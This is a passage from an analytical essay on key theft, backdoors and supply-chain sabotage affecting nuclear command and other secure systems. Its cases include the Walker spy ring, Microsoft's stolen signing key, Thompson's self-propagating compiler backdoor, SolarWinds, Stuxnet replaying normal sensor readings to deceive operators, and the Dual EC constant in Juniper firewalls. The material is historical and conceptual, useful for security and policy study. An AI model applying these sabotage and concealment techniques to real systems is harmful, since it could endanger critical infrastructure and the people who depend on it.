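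It is hard to tell how much Walker's material helped North Vietnam. Oleg Kalugin, who first managed Walker for the KGB, said that North Vietnam benefited from it, and others have claimed that it helped Hanoi anticipate B-52 raids. Solomatin, who later helped decide what intelligence Hanoi received, said that the KGB passed on very little, and only in general terms, because it did not want to expose Walker. When American commandos raided the Son Tay prison camp in 1970, they found the prisoners gone. Smith wonders whether the Soviets had read about the raid in advance and warned Hanoi, but he admits that they might not have risked such a good source for it. Solomatin's account fits the way the British treated Ultra, and unproven stories like the one about Son Tay are weak evidence against it.

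The worst possible damage never occurred, because the two navies never fought each other.

### Reading and forging

A spy with a cipher machine and the right key can decipher recorded messages and encipher false orders. If a ship's crew trusts any message that deciphers correctly, the spy can give the crew orders. If the crew also checks an authentication tag made with a separate key, a spy who has only the cipher key can read messages but cannot forge them.

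| What the thief copies | Can the thief read messages? | Can the thief forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cipher key, where receivers trust anything that deciphers | Yes | Yes |
| Shared cipher key, where receivers also check a tag made with another key | Yes | No |
| Shared key for making and checking tags | No | Yes |
| Private key for digital signatures | No | Yes |
| Public key for checking signatures | No | No |

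Forging has to happen while receivers still accept the key. Reading does not, which is why Walker's expired lists had a market.

Neither Smith nor Naval History describes any forged orders in the Walker case. A forgery would have endangered the operation, because the supposed sender could have denied sending it. Reading recorded messages left no trace for the Navy to find.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

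In 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen private key to read American officials' email. When someone logs in to an email service like Microsoft's, an identity system gives the person's computer a token, a short digital pass that names the user. The system signs the token with a private key, and the mail server checks the signature before opening the mailbox. The stolen key could not decipher anything, but the hackers could use it to forge a valid-looking token in anyone's name and read the mail without knowing the person's password.

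The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official US account. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw made its mail servers accept it for company and government accounts too. The hacking group Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

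The State Department discovered the theft. It had paid extra for a log of access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when the pattern of access looked unusual. The rule had given false alarms before, and these alerts could also have been false, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. British investigators relied on its early advice and spent two days collecting the victims' devices. Ten days after the call, Microsoft realized that somebody else was signing tokens with its key.

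Like the two navies, Microsoft first looked for the leak in the wrong place, but it found the real cause in days instead of years. One reason is that the hackers had to present their forged passes to Microsoft's own servers, which could record each use, whereas the Soviets deciphered their recordings on their own machines. The hackers kept trying to use the key after Microsoft cancelled it, and because no legitimate system still used it, every attempt helped Microsoft trace them.

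Microsoft has been much less successful at explaining the theft. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including a disloyal employee and a quantum computer that could break its cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a file saved when a computer crashed. It soon realized that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. The board considered this serious, because a company that does not know how a key was stolen cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

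### How long a stolen key is useful

Suppose a spy has access to a navy's keys for *A* days and leaves with copies of keys that will remain in use for another *R* days. The navy is exposed for up to *A* + *R* days. It can reduce *R* by changing keys more often and handing them out later, but neither measure reduces *A*.

For the Walker ring, *A* was about 16 years, from Walker's visit to the embassy until Whitworth left the Navy in October 1983. If Whitworth had left with three months of future keys, eliminating those three months would have shortened the exposure by only about 1.5 per cent. The KW-7's keys already changed every day, but they were listed well in advance. There may have been gaps within the 16 years, since Walker sometimes held posts with less access and said he made only two deliveries a year. But more frequent key changes would not have created those gaps.

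Replacing keys often helps much more when the thief gets in only once. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that Storm-0558 took the key during a break-in between April and August 2021. Microsoft had meant to retire the key that March, but it stopped changing its consumer keys after a manual change caused a large outage. If the theft happened in 2021, replacing the keys every month, as the board now suggests, would have made the stolen one worthless more than a year before the hackers used it. If they still had a way in by 2023, they could have stolen the new key as well.

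### Sharing a secret between two people

After Walker's arrest, the Navy required two people to be present whenever anyone handled keys. A retired Navy cryptologist who commented on Schneier's 2005 post remembered a safe inside another safe, with one group holding the outer combination and another holding the inner one. He called the scheduling a "nightmare" because someone from each group always had to be available.

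Mathematics offers a more flexible version, called secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It spreads a secret across several people so that any two of them can recover it and one alone learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 5. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and writes the formula

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 17),

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first officer gets *f*(1) = 8, the second *f*(2) = 11 and the third *f*(3) = 14.

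Any two officers can now find the secret. The first and second see that the value rises by 3 when *x* rises by 1, so they subtract 3 from 8 to get *f*(0) = 5. The first and third see a rise of 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and also get 5. The second and third subtract 3 twice from 11 and get 5 as well.

Working alone, the first officer knows only that the secret plus the random number leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the random number would be 8, and if the secret were 12, the random number would be 13, since 25 leaves a remainder of 8. Every secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one random number, so all 17 remain equally likely. Secret sharing therefore avoids the head start in guessing that the split codes of the early nuclear locks gave each officer. It is also more reliable, because the other officers can still open the lock if any one of them is ill or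 dead. A real system would use a number far larger than 17, so that nobody could try every secret.

Splitting a secret into shares does not protect it from two officers who work together, and Walker easily found a partner. The secret is also vulnerable when the officers combine their shares, because it is then all in one place and anyone who can see it can copy it.

### Keys that nobody has to carry

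The Defense Department also introduced key lists that photocopiers could not reproduce, although Walker had mostly used a miniature camera. Electronic delivery avoids paper altogether. In over-the-air rekeying, a central station encrypts a new key with one the ships already have and sends it by radio. The ships' machines load it directly, so a supply ship no longer needs a safe full of future keys.

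But the new key is only as safe as the key that protects it in transit. A thief who has a copy of the protecting key can record the transmission, extract the new key and keep reading messages. To shut the thief out, the owner must at some point deliver a fresh key by a route the thief cannot reach. Some military equipment also lets operators copy an electronic key into a handheld device and carry it to another machine, which is convenient for the crew but also makes it easier for a spy to steal the key.

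Tamper-resistant hardware can keep the key out of operators' hands. A hardware security module is a device that stores a private key and signs messages for authorized users, but is built never to release the key. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company announced in September 2024 that it had moved the keys that sign its access tokens into protected hardware, with automatic key replacement. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that about 95 per cent of the virtual machines that sign tokens for its business identity service now run on a system that protects keys better.

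An insider can still use the hardware to sign a false message, but cannot take the key away, so the forging should stop when the insider loses access. A record of every signature would also help, as long as somebody else checks it. Google now gives many of its tokens a unique number and enters it in a database, so that its servers can reject a token that Google never issued, even if the signature is valid. An email server can check the database instantly, but a submerged submarine usually cannot contact its command to check whether an order is on the list.

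None of these measures stops people from stealing messages they need to read for their work. Walker's son Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier Nimitz, needed no keys to copy more than 1,500 documents for the KGB, including papers on the control of nuclear weapons.

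## Why states hide a break-in to a rival's controls, and what that does in a crisis

A state that breaks into a rival's nuclear controls will try to keep the break-in secret, as the KGB kept Walker's spying secret for 17 years. But nuclear-armed states avoid war partly because each knows what the other could do to it, and a hidden break-in leaves the victim mistaken about what its rival could do.

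*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that nuclear weapons deter an enemy from attacking only if it knows about them. A state can reveal its weapons without helping an enemy much, because even a well-informed enemy cannot count on stopping every missile, and a single one can destroy a city. The Soviet Union was secretive about most military matters, but it paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases.

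Access to a rival's computers usually depends on a flaw that the rival has not noticed. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. To make a threat that doesn't sound like a bluff, an intruder therefore has to give details that show the rival what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. The intruder could get a better bargain by revealing its access, but the rival cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw unrepaired afterwards.

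Suppose two nuclear-armed states quarrel over territory, and one has secretly gained the ability to cut off the other's launch orders. The intruder sees no need to back down. The victim stands its ground too, because it thinks its missiles still protect it. The victim would probably compromise if it knew about the break-in, but the intruder cannot reveal it. The victim's allies may also take risks, relying on protection that no longer exists.

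Gartzke and Lindsay work out how such a crisis unfolds depending on whether anyone has broken in and what the target finds. The target can also raise a false alarm.

| What the target finds | Nobody has broken in | A rival has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely, because the two sides disagree about who is stronger |
| A break-in that it cannot fix in time | The rival can bluff, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons | The rival can extract concessions, or the target may fire before it loses its weapons |
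| A break-in that it fixes | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

A rival can sometimes use a break-in as a threat, for example if it has planted devices in hardware the target cannot reach quickly. But the target can go back on any concession once it has repaired its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is likely to get in, and the weak one is unlikely to notice and may be willing to risk war.

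They argue from theory and describe no crisis in which this has happened. They also think that the risk of nuclear war is still tiny and that attacks on nuclear controls raise it only slightly, although even a slight increase matters when the result could be so terrible.

### CANOPY WING

CANOPY WING, an alleged secret American programme from the Cold War, illustrates what a hidden attack on nuclear controls might involve. An East German intelligence officer obtained papers about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the papers listed ways to short-circuit Soviet communications with microscopic carbon fibres, jam them just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not retaliate, and destroy hardened command bunkers. The papers also proposed using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

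The evidence for all this is thin. Gartzke and Lindsay rely on one article, which Benjamin Fischer published in 2014, and they call the details "sketchy". The papers on CANOPY WING also came from East German foreign intelligence, which worked with the KGB from 1981 to 1989 on Project RYaN, an effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. American planners may well have studied such attacks, but even if the papers are genuine, a list of methods does not prove that any of them worked or that American leaders meant to use them.

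The combination of jamming and bombing in the papers makes military sense. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that an enemy who loses its communications will eventually restore them, and will then expect an attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, similarly calls a "kill switch" for a rival's nuclear controls fanciful and thinks a state could at best hope for a "pause button". Nuclear-armed states probably have several separate ways to send orders, and an attack would not work equally well on all of them. A pause is useful mainly to a state that is ready to destroy the weapons before the pause ends, so a state that finds a rival in its controls has reason to fear that it will be bombed.

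### A game of chicken with a hidden attack

*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017) models this problem mathematically, starting with the game of chicken. Two states in a nuclear stand-off each choose to stand firm or submit. If only one stands firm, it wins and scores *w*, while the other submits and scores *s*. If both submit, they compromise and each scores *c*. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war and each scores *d*, for disaster. Each state prefers winning, followed by compromise, submission and disaster.

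In an equilibrium, neither state can do better by changing only its own behaviour. This game has two equilibria in which one state stands firm and the other submits, so there is no war. In a third, each state chooses at random. If both have the same payoffs, each stands firm with probability

(*w* − *c*) / ((*w* − *c*) + (*s* − *d*)).

Suppose a state gets 2 for winning, 1 for a compromise in which both submit, 0 for submitting while its rival stands firm, and −9 for the disaster that follows if both stand firm. Each state then stands firm with probability 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Against such a rival, standing firm earns an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and submitting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Because the two choices are equally good, neither state has a reason to stop choosing at random. Both stand firm 1 per cent of the time, resulting in disaster.

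Now suppose one state can attack the other's controls, and both know the chance that the victim's launch will fail. If that chance is 50 per cent, the intruder still stands firm 10 per cent of the time, but the victim now stands firm 20 per cent of the time. The victim has to stand firm more often because the intruder has less to fear from a clash and would otherwise always stand firm. Both now stand firm in 2 per cent of crises. The victim's launch fails in half of these, which leaves the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, as before.

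This result is less reassuring than it looks, because Soper counts only wars in which both sides' weapons work. If the victim's launch fails, he scores the victim as if it had submitted, even though the intruder has fired nuclear weapons at it. If those cases count too, the chance of a nuclear attack has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. In a later version of the game, Soper does treat a one-sided attack as a disaster for the state that suffers it.

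Once the chance of disabling the victim's launch passes a threshold, which is 90 per cent with these payoffs, the intruder does better by standing firm whatever the victim does. The victim knows this and submits, so there is no war. If each state can disable the other's launch with a 95 per cent chance, both always stand firm. Both launches then succeed in only 0.25 per cent of crises, but exactly one succeeds in 9.5 per cent. Soper expects the threshold to be close to 100 per cent in real crises, because nuclear war is so much worse than backing down. If disaster scored −99 instead of −9, for example, the threshold would be 99 per cent.

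A strong attack by one side prevents war in this game only because the victim knows about it. Soper also considers states that do not know how strong their rival's attack is. A state with a strong attack always stands firm, and a state without one may do the same if it thinks its rival is unlikely to have one.

For example, suppose a state has no such attack but thinks there is a chance *h* that its rival secretly has one that would almost certainly disable its weapons. The rival stands firm if it has the attack and submits if it does not, and a one-sided nuclear strike scores −9 for the victim. On average, the state scores 2(1 − *h*) − 9*h* by standing firm and 1 − *h* by submitting, so standing firm is better whenever *h* is below 10 per cent.

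A state that puts *h* at 5 per cent will therefore stand firm. If its estimate is right, it faces a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear strike in each crisis, compared with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the original game. It would submit if it knew the rival had the attack, because 0 is better than −9, but the rival cannot prove that it has the attack without losing it. Suspicion makes this state more cautious, since it submits if it puts *h* above 10 per cent.

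The states in this example have only one move and cannot negotiate, and nobody knows what real leaders' payoffs are. But the example does show that a hidden attack can cause a war even if neither side is reckless or irrational.

### What 580 players did

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested how people behave when they can launch such an attack or know that a rival can. They ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams at places including Stanford, the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the mild scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In the severe one, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

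The researchers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear controls. Others had a vulnerability, which meant the neighbour had an exploit against them. The rest had both or neither. The teams with an exploit read that it would probably work and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The description of the vulnerability used almost the same words.

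| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, mild scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the mild scenario. In the severe one, 81 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 per cent of those with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

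These percentages come from small groups. Only nine of the 97 teams that played the severe scenario used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent amounts to two or three teams and could easily be chance. The gap between teams with and without an exploit is harder to attribute to chance. About half the teams had an exploit, so if the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is about 1 in 500.

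Players' most common reason for using the exploit was to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the severe scenario, 39 of the 43 teams' plans for disarming the neighbour included an exploit, and nineteen combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. One team planned to break into the controls, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then retake the lost territory. Many players also thought hacking was less likely than bombing to escalate the conflict, because it was harder to see and trace.

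Players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. Over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the severe scenario. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own attack is more dangerous than fear of a rival's attack.

### Does a vulnerable state shoot first?

Many strategists had expected that discovering a break-in would make a state more likely to strike. Acton warns that a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons may use them while it can, probably in a limited way to frighten the enemy into backing down. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who wrote that a state facing "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning and response systems might strike first. Gartzke and Lindsay think the discovery could also persuade a state to compromise, because it would learn that it is weaker than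 it thought.

The players mostly reacted in that more cautious way. In their written plans, none of them gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the mild scenario and 48 per cent in the severe one said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several explained that they doubted their own weapons would work.

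It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this restraint. The teams had no live opponent, so nobody responded to their plans and no vulnerable team saw its communications fail mid-crisis. Only 16 per cent of the players said they had nuclear expertise. The researchers deliberately made the exploit unrealistically strong, reasoning that if it had no effect on players, a weaker one would not either. It did have an effect, so the results do not show how leaders would behave with the partial, unreliable access a real state is more likely to have.

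The game also did not test the case that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most, in which the victim does not know about the break-in and so has no reason to be cautious. The researchers told the vulnerable teams about their weakness. Those teams' restraint is therefore evidence against the fear that a discovered break-in will provoke a first strike, but not against the cyber commitment problem. The teams with an exploit behaved much as Gartzke and Lindsay had feared.

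Knowing about a vulnerability could also lead to war more slowly. Some teams planned to let lower commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons, so that a break-in could not prevent retaliation. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its controls. Acton adds that a state might remove its permissive action links for fear that a rival could hack them and lock its weapons. Each of these measures makes weapons more likely to work when needed but also more likely to be used by mistake or without authorization, and a computer fault mistaken for a hack might then be enough to start a war.

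*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) reassesses the debate and argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. If a few central hubs handle everything, a rival can be more confident of disabling them and may be tempted to strike first. A network with many small hubs and many routes between them makes the rival less sure of success, but it is also more complicated. If it carries both nuclear and conventional traffic, accidents become more likely.

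Schneider thinks a rival would find it extremely difficult to disable central command. She is more worried about attacks that corrupt data, because operators who discover a few false readings may stop trusting the rest. If their forces are already on alert and lower commanders have authority to fire, this confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use. She derives these claims from network theory and has not tested them. She notes that people have so far been very cautious about false nuclear alarms.

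The fear that a vulnerable state will quickly strike first looks overstated, though the evidence comes mainly from one wargame. There is more reason to worry that a state with an exploit will trust it too much and that a vulnerable state will loosen its own controls.

### Spying that looks like an attack

A state may break into a rival's nuclear controls only to see whether the rival is preparing to fire. Satellites in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously, but an intruder in the rival's network might be able to track its mobile missiles all the time. Both sides could be safer if each could see that the other was not about to attack.

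The target cannot easily tell spying from sabotage, since both may exploit the same flaw. Acton points out that investigators may need a long time to work out what a piece of malicious software does. Even if they establish that it only copies information, the rival might still use the flaw to cause damage until they find and fix it. The stolen information may also be dangerous in itself, because a rival needs a mobile missile's location to destroy it.

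Finding an intruder in its network can alarm a state more than knowing that a satellite is overhead. A state that camouflages its missiles usually doesn't know whether the camouflage has worked, so it can hope that it has. Once it finds an intruder, it knows that at least one of its defences has failed, and if it is already in a crisis, it may conclude that an attack is coming.

Ordinary spying carried a similar risk in the Cold War. History News Network's *American Stasi spy tells his story* describes an American plan to fly fighter jets close enough to Soviet airspace to set off alarms, so that American reconnaissance could observe Soviet emergency procedures. Jeffrey Carney, an American secretly working for East German intelligence, learned of the plan a few hours in advance and worried that the Soviet Union would mistake the flights for an attack and retaliate.

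A state may also blame the wrong intruder. In February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq when it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. In a nuclear crisis, leaders might have to respond before investigators could correct such a mistake.

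A state could cause the same alarm without targeting nuclear controls. The United States uses some of its satellites and communication links for both nuclear and conventional operations, and other countries may do the same. Software that a rival meant for a conventional network could therefore reach nuclear systems by accident. Acton notes that American policy when he wrote explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on the country's nuclear controls.

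### Promises not to break in

Acton suggests that nuclear-armed states could agree not to conduct any cyber operations, including spying, against each other's nuclear controls. He accepts that nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, but thinks fear of discovery and a response in kind could help enforce it.

He cites a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through hacking for commercial advantage. In 2018 an American counterintelligence agency judged that there was less Chinese hacking than before the agreement. This is a fairly weak precedent for a ban on entering nuclear controls. Commercial theft involves many break-ins, so investigators can see whether the number falls, but a state could violate the nuclear ban with a single break-in that it kept in reserve for years.

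Gartzke and Lindsay are more doubtful about a ban. They point out that deceptive attacks are hard to monitor, and expect that even the United States, which might benefit from a ban, would still want to prepare such attacks in case deterrence failed. A ban would also have to specify which systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces it covered, and it would forbid some spying that might reassure both sides.

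The wargame gives another reason for doubt. Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability had the most reason to fear retaliation in kind. In the mild scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it, and teams with both were about half as likely to do so. In the severe scenario, 92 per cent of teams with both used their exploit, compared with 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit. The lack of a live opponent may have made them bolder. Still, fear of retaliation seems to have restrained them only when the stakes were low, and a ban would be most needed when the stakes were high.

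More modest promises look easier to keep. Acton proposes that states assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve an operation against another state's nuclear controls. He also wants planners to give the leader at least one alternative that leaves those controls alone. A state can adopt these rules without waiting for its rivals. They would make it less likely that an intelligence agency starts a crisis its leaders never considered, but they would not stop a leader who wanted a hidden advantage.

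States can also make break-ins less useful. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more hubs and more routes between them, so that a rival cannot be sure of disabling enough of the system. Gartzke and Lindsay add that the owner should find a way to show rivals that its controls would keep working after an attack. Keeping less information in one place also helps. For example, only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so a spy in the headquarters network cannot steal its position.

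Even an owner that distrusts its rival can use these defences, but it has to trust its own equipment. Extra routes give little protection if they all depend on the same compromised part. Schneider thinks a hidden flaw in components that many weapons share, such as microchips, could make a rival confident enough to risk a first strike, although planting one would take years.

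## Tampering before delivery and overrides kept by the maker

Suppose the keypad on the island depends on a single microchip. The state can guard the bunker constantly, but other people handled the chip before it arrived. Engineers designed it, partly from ready-made blocks of circuitry bought from other firms. Software turned the design into a layout, and a factory printed the layout in silicon. Other companies then tested the chip, soldered it to a board and shipped it.

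| Stage | Who could alter the chip | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An engineer, or a supplier of ready-made circuitry | A design that does everything the owner asked for, and perhaps something else |
| Layout | Anyone who has altered the design software | The correct design on the screen |
| Manufacture | The factory's staff | A chip that behaves like all the others |
| Testing | Whoever writes or runs the tests | A pass certificate |
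| Assembly and delivery | Assemblers, shippers, customs officers or a false supplier | A sealed box with the right label |
| Use and repair | Technicians, or whoever sends software updates | A routine repair or update |

Eames (2020) writes in *On the Risk of Development-Time Subversion* that keeping outsiders away from these stages helps, but that no practical project can shut them out completely. Eames works at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. In one of his examples, the United States quietly replaced ten tons of electronic equipment at its Moscow embassy in 1984 after a tip from another government. A few of the embassy's IBM typewriters turned out to contain sophisticated bugs, which the typists had no reason to suspect because the machines typed normally.

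Sandia avoids some of the risk by making chips in its own factory. Dondero, Draper and Dodd (2015), in *Securing Trusted Rad-Hard Electronics for the Future*, count more than 25,000 deliveries of its radiation-resistant chips for nuclear weapons. They worry that parts from the wider supply chain could be cloned, or could contain kill switches or hidden communications ports. The government also accredits outside factories, but the most important one belonged to IBM until 2015, when IBM handed it to GlobalFoundries, a company then owned by Abu Dhabi. One proposed remedy is to have one factory make the transistors and another add the wiring. A saboteur in the first factory would then struggle to tell what the chip was for, or where to change it.

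### Clean source code and an altered program

Software has the same problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained why reading the source code might not be enough to find a backdoor.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, began by altering a compiler so that whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source code showed no sign of this, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration.

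He could hide that too, because a compiler is itself a program, and programmers use the existing compiler to translate the next version. He made a second change so that whenever the altered compiler translated a compiler, it inserted both changes into the new one. He then deleted them from the source code. The source code of both programs was then clean, but every new compiler still contained the changes and every new login program accepted his password.

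A compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. In a harmless example from Thompson, the compiler had to translate the symbol "\v" into character number 11. Someone had to write the number 11 in the source code once. After that, the source code could simply define "\v" as "\v", because the working compiler already contained the number and would build it into each new version.

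Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and he thought tampering would be even harder to detect in the tiny built-in programs that run a processor. Almost no computer in the world would meet that standard if it were taken literally. But the altered compiler must recognize the programs it is meant to change, so thoroughly rewriting them might defeat it. An owner with a second, independent compiler can also compare the results to look for tampering.

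Still, spies have used a simpler version. In 2019 Russian hackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its products. Early the next year they swapped in an altered source file while the system was building an update, then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the update with its genuine private key, so checking the signature did not reveal the tampering, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. One was the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The department said the malicious software had reached only its business networks.

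### Hardware Trojans

A malicious change to a chip is called a hardware Trojan. It usually has a trigger, which detects some rare condition, and a payload, which then acts. The payload might leak a key, make the chip fail, or weaken the random numbers the chip uses to make its keys.

The trigger lets the Trojan survive testing. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need almost 585 years to try them all. Ordinary tests check that a chip does what its designers intended, and a dormant Trojan doesn't interfere with that. Dondero and colleagues want assurance that a part does "nothing more and nothing less than intended", but "nothing more" is much harder to establish than "nothing less".

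A Trojan is also hard to use. Somebody has to plant it years ahead, in a part that will end up in the right weapon, and then trigger it at the right moment. A chip in a sealed device that receives few outside signals may be almost impossible to reach with a trigger signal. A built-in timer would need no signal, but nobody can know years in advance when a war will start.

No government has publicly proved that a rival planted a Trojan inside one of its chips. The best-known allegation is a 2018 Bloomberg report that China had tampered with hardware in servers used by American companies. The companies strongly denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered server. *The Big Hack's Nuclear Implications*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, treats the report as a warning while noting the denials. NTI advises governments to assume that nuclear weapons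 systems "may already be compromised". That is a sensible rule for designers, who should avoid depending on any one part, but the Bloomberg story adds little to the case for it.

### Stuxnet and the pagers

The evidence for other kinds of physical sabotage is much better. Stuxnet altered the small computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. According to the German engineer Ralph Langner's analysis, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the machinery, so the operators saw a healthy plant on their screens. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges, and outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them.

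The false readings worked because the operators monitored the plant through equipment that Stuxnet controlled. Extra screens don't help if one compromised controller feeds them all, which is why the American rule on independent warning sensors requires the sensors to work by different physical principles.

Natanz was not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in, probably on a memory stick or a contractor's laptop. The attackers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, also needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, reportedly, centrifuges of the same type to practise on. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid digital signatures, made with private keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

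Israel attacked Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, through pagers and walkie-talkies sold to the group. On 17 September 2024 thousands of the pagers exploded across Lebanon and in Syria, and the walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the operation.

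Hezbollah had bought the pagers because it thought Israel could track mobile phones too easily. They carried the name of a Taiwanese brand, Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Two former Israeli agents told the American broadcaster CBS that Israel had set up front companies to make the sale, and that Hezbollah had been buying booby-trapped walkie-talkies for about ten years. Reuters reported that Hezbollah put the new pagers through airport scanners to see whether they would set off an alarm. The pagers set off no alarm and received messages properly.

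The Stuxnet attack depended on getting malware into one guarded building, while the pager attack depended on a customer trusting a supplier. In both cases, a sensible precaution by the victim left an opening. Iran kept its plant off the internet, so it relied on devices that people carried in. Hezbollah had to buy thousands of replacement devices because it had given up its phones.

Both weapons would also become useless once discovered. Israel reportedly set off the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the tampering. In a crisis, an intruder with hidden access to nuclear controls would feel the same pressure to act before losing that access.

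### An override that changed hands

Sometimes a maker deliberately builds in an override, a hidden or reserved control that lets the maker or its government read, locate or disable a product after somebody else owns it. The permissive action links on American bombs in Europe worked similarly, since an ally could hold the bomb while the United States kept the code.

In the 1990s the US government promoted Clipper, an encryption chip that would have let it recover the keys to other people's messages. The NSA calls this kind of access NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". The history of a firewall made by the American company Juniper Networks shows how such access can pass to someone else.

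Juniper's NetScreen firewalls encrypted the traffic between an organization's offices, and the US government was among the users. Encryption needs random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can work out the keys. From October 2008 the firewalls used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and a US standards agency had approved.

Dual EC keeps a secret number called its state. It computes an output from the state and a public constant *Q*, and its next state from the state and another public constant, *P*. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the constants might know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*.

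To illustrate with ordinary multiplication, suppose *Q* is 7 and *d* is 3, so that *P* is 21. If the state is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who sees the output and knows *d* can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105, and then predict every later output. Here anyone can find *d* by dividing 21 by 7. The real *P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which multiplying is easy but nobody has published a practical way to undo it. *Q* is in effect a public key, and *d* is the private key to a backdoor.

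Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the standard's, and never explained how it chose that value. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened next from dozens of versions of the firewall's software. In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced its *Q* with another. The firewalls still encrypted traffic and their random numbers still looked random, but whoever made the new *Q* could presumably read the traffic. By April 2013 someone had also added a hidden password that gave full control of the firewall.

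In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly suggested that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be breakable. Juniper reassured its customers that it used its own constants and passed the output through a second generator, which would hide the pattern. But the firewalls were by then shipping with the intruder's constant, and a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. The laboratory that certified the product had missed the error.

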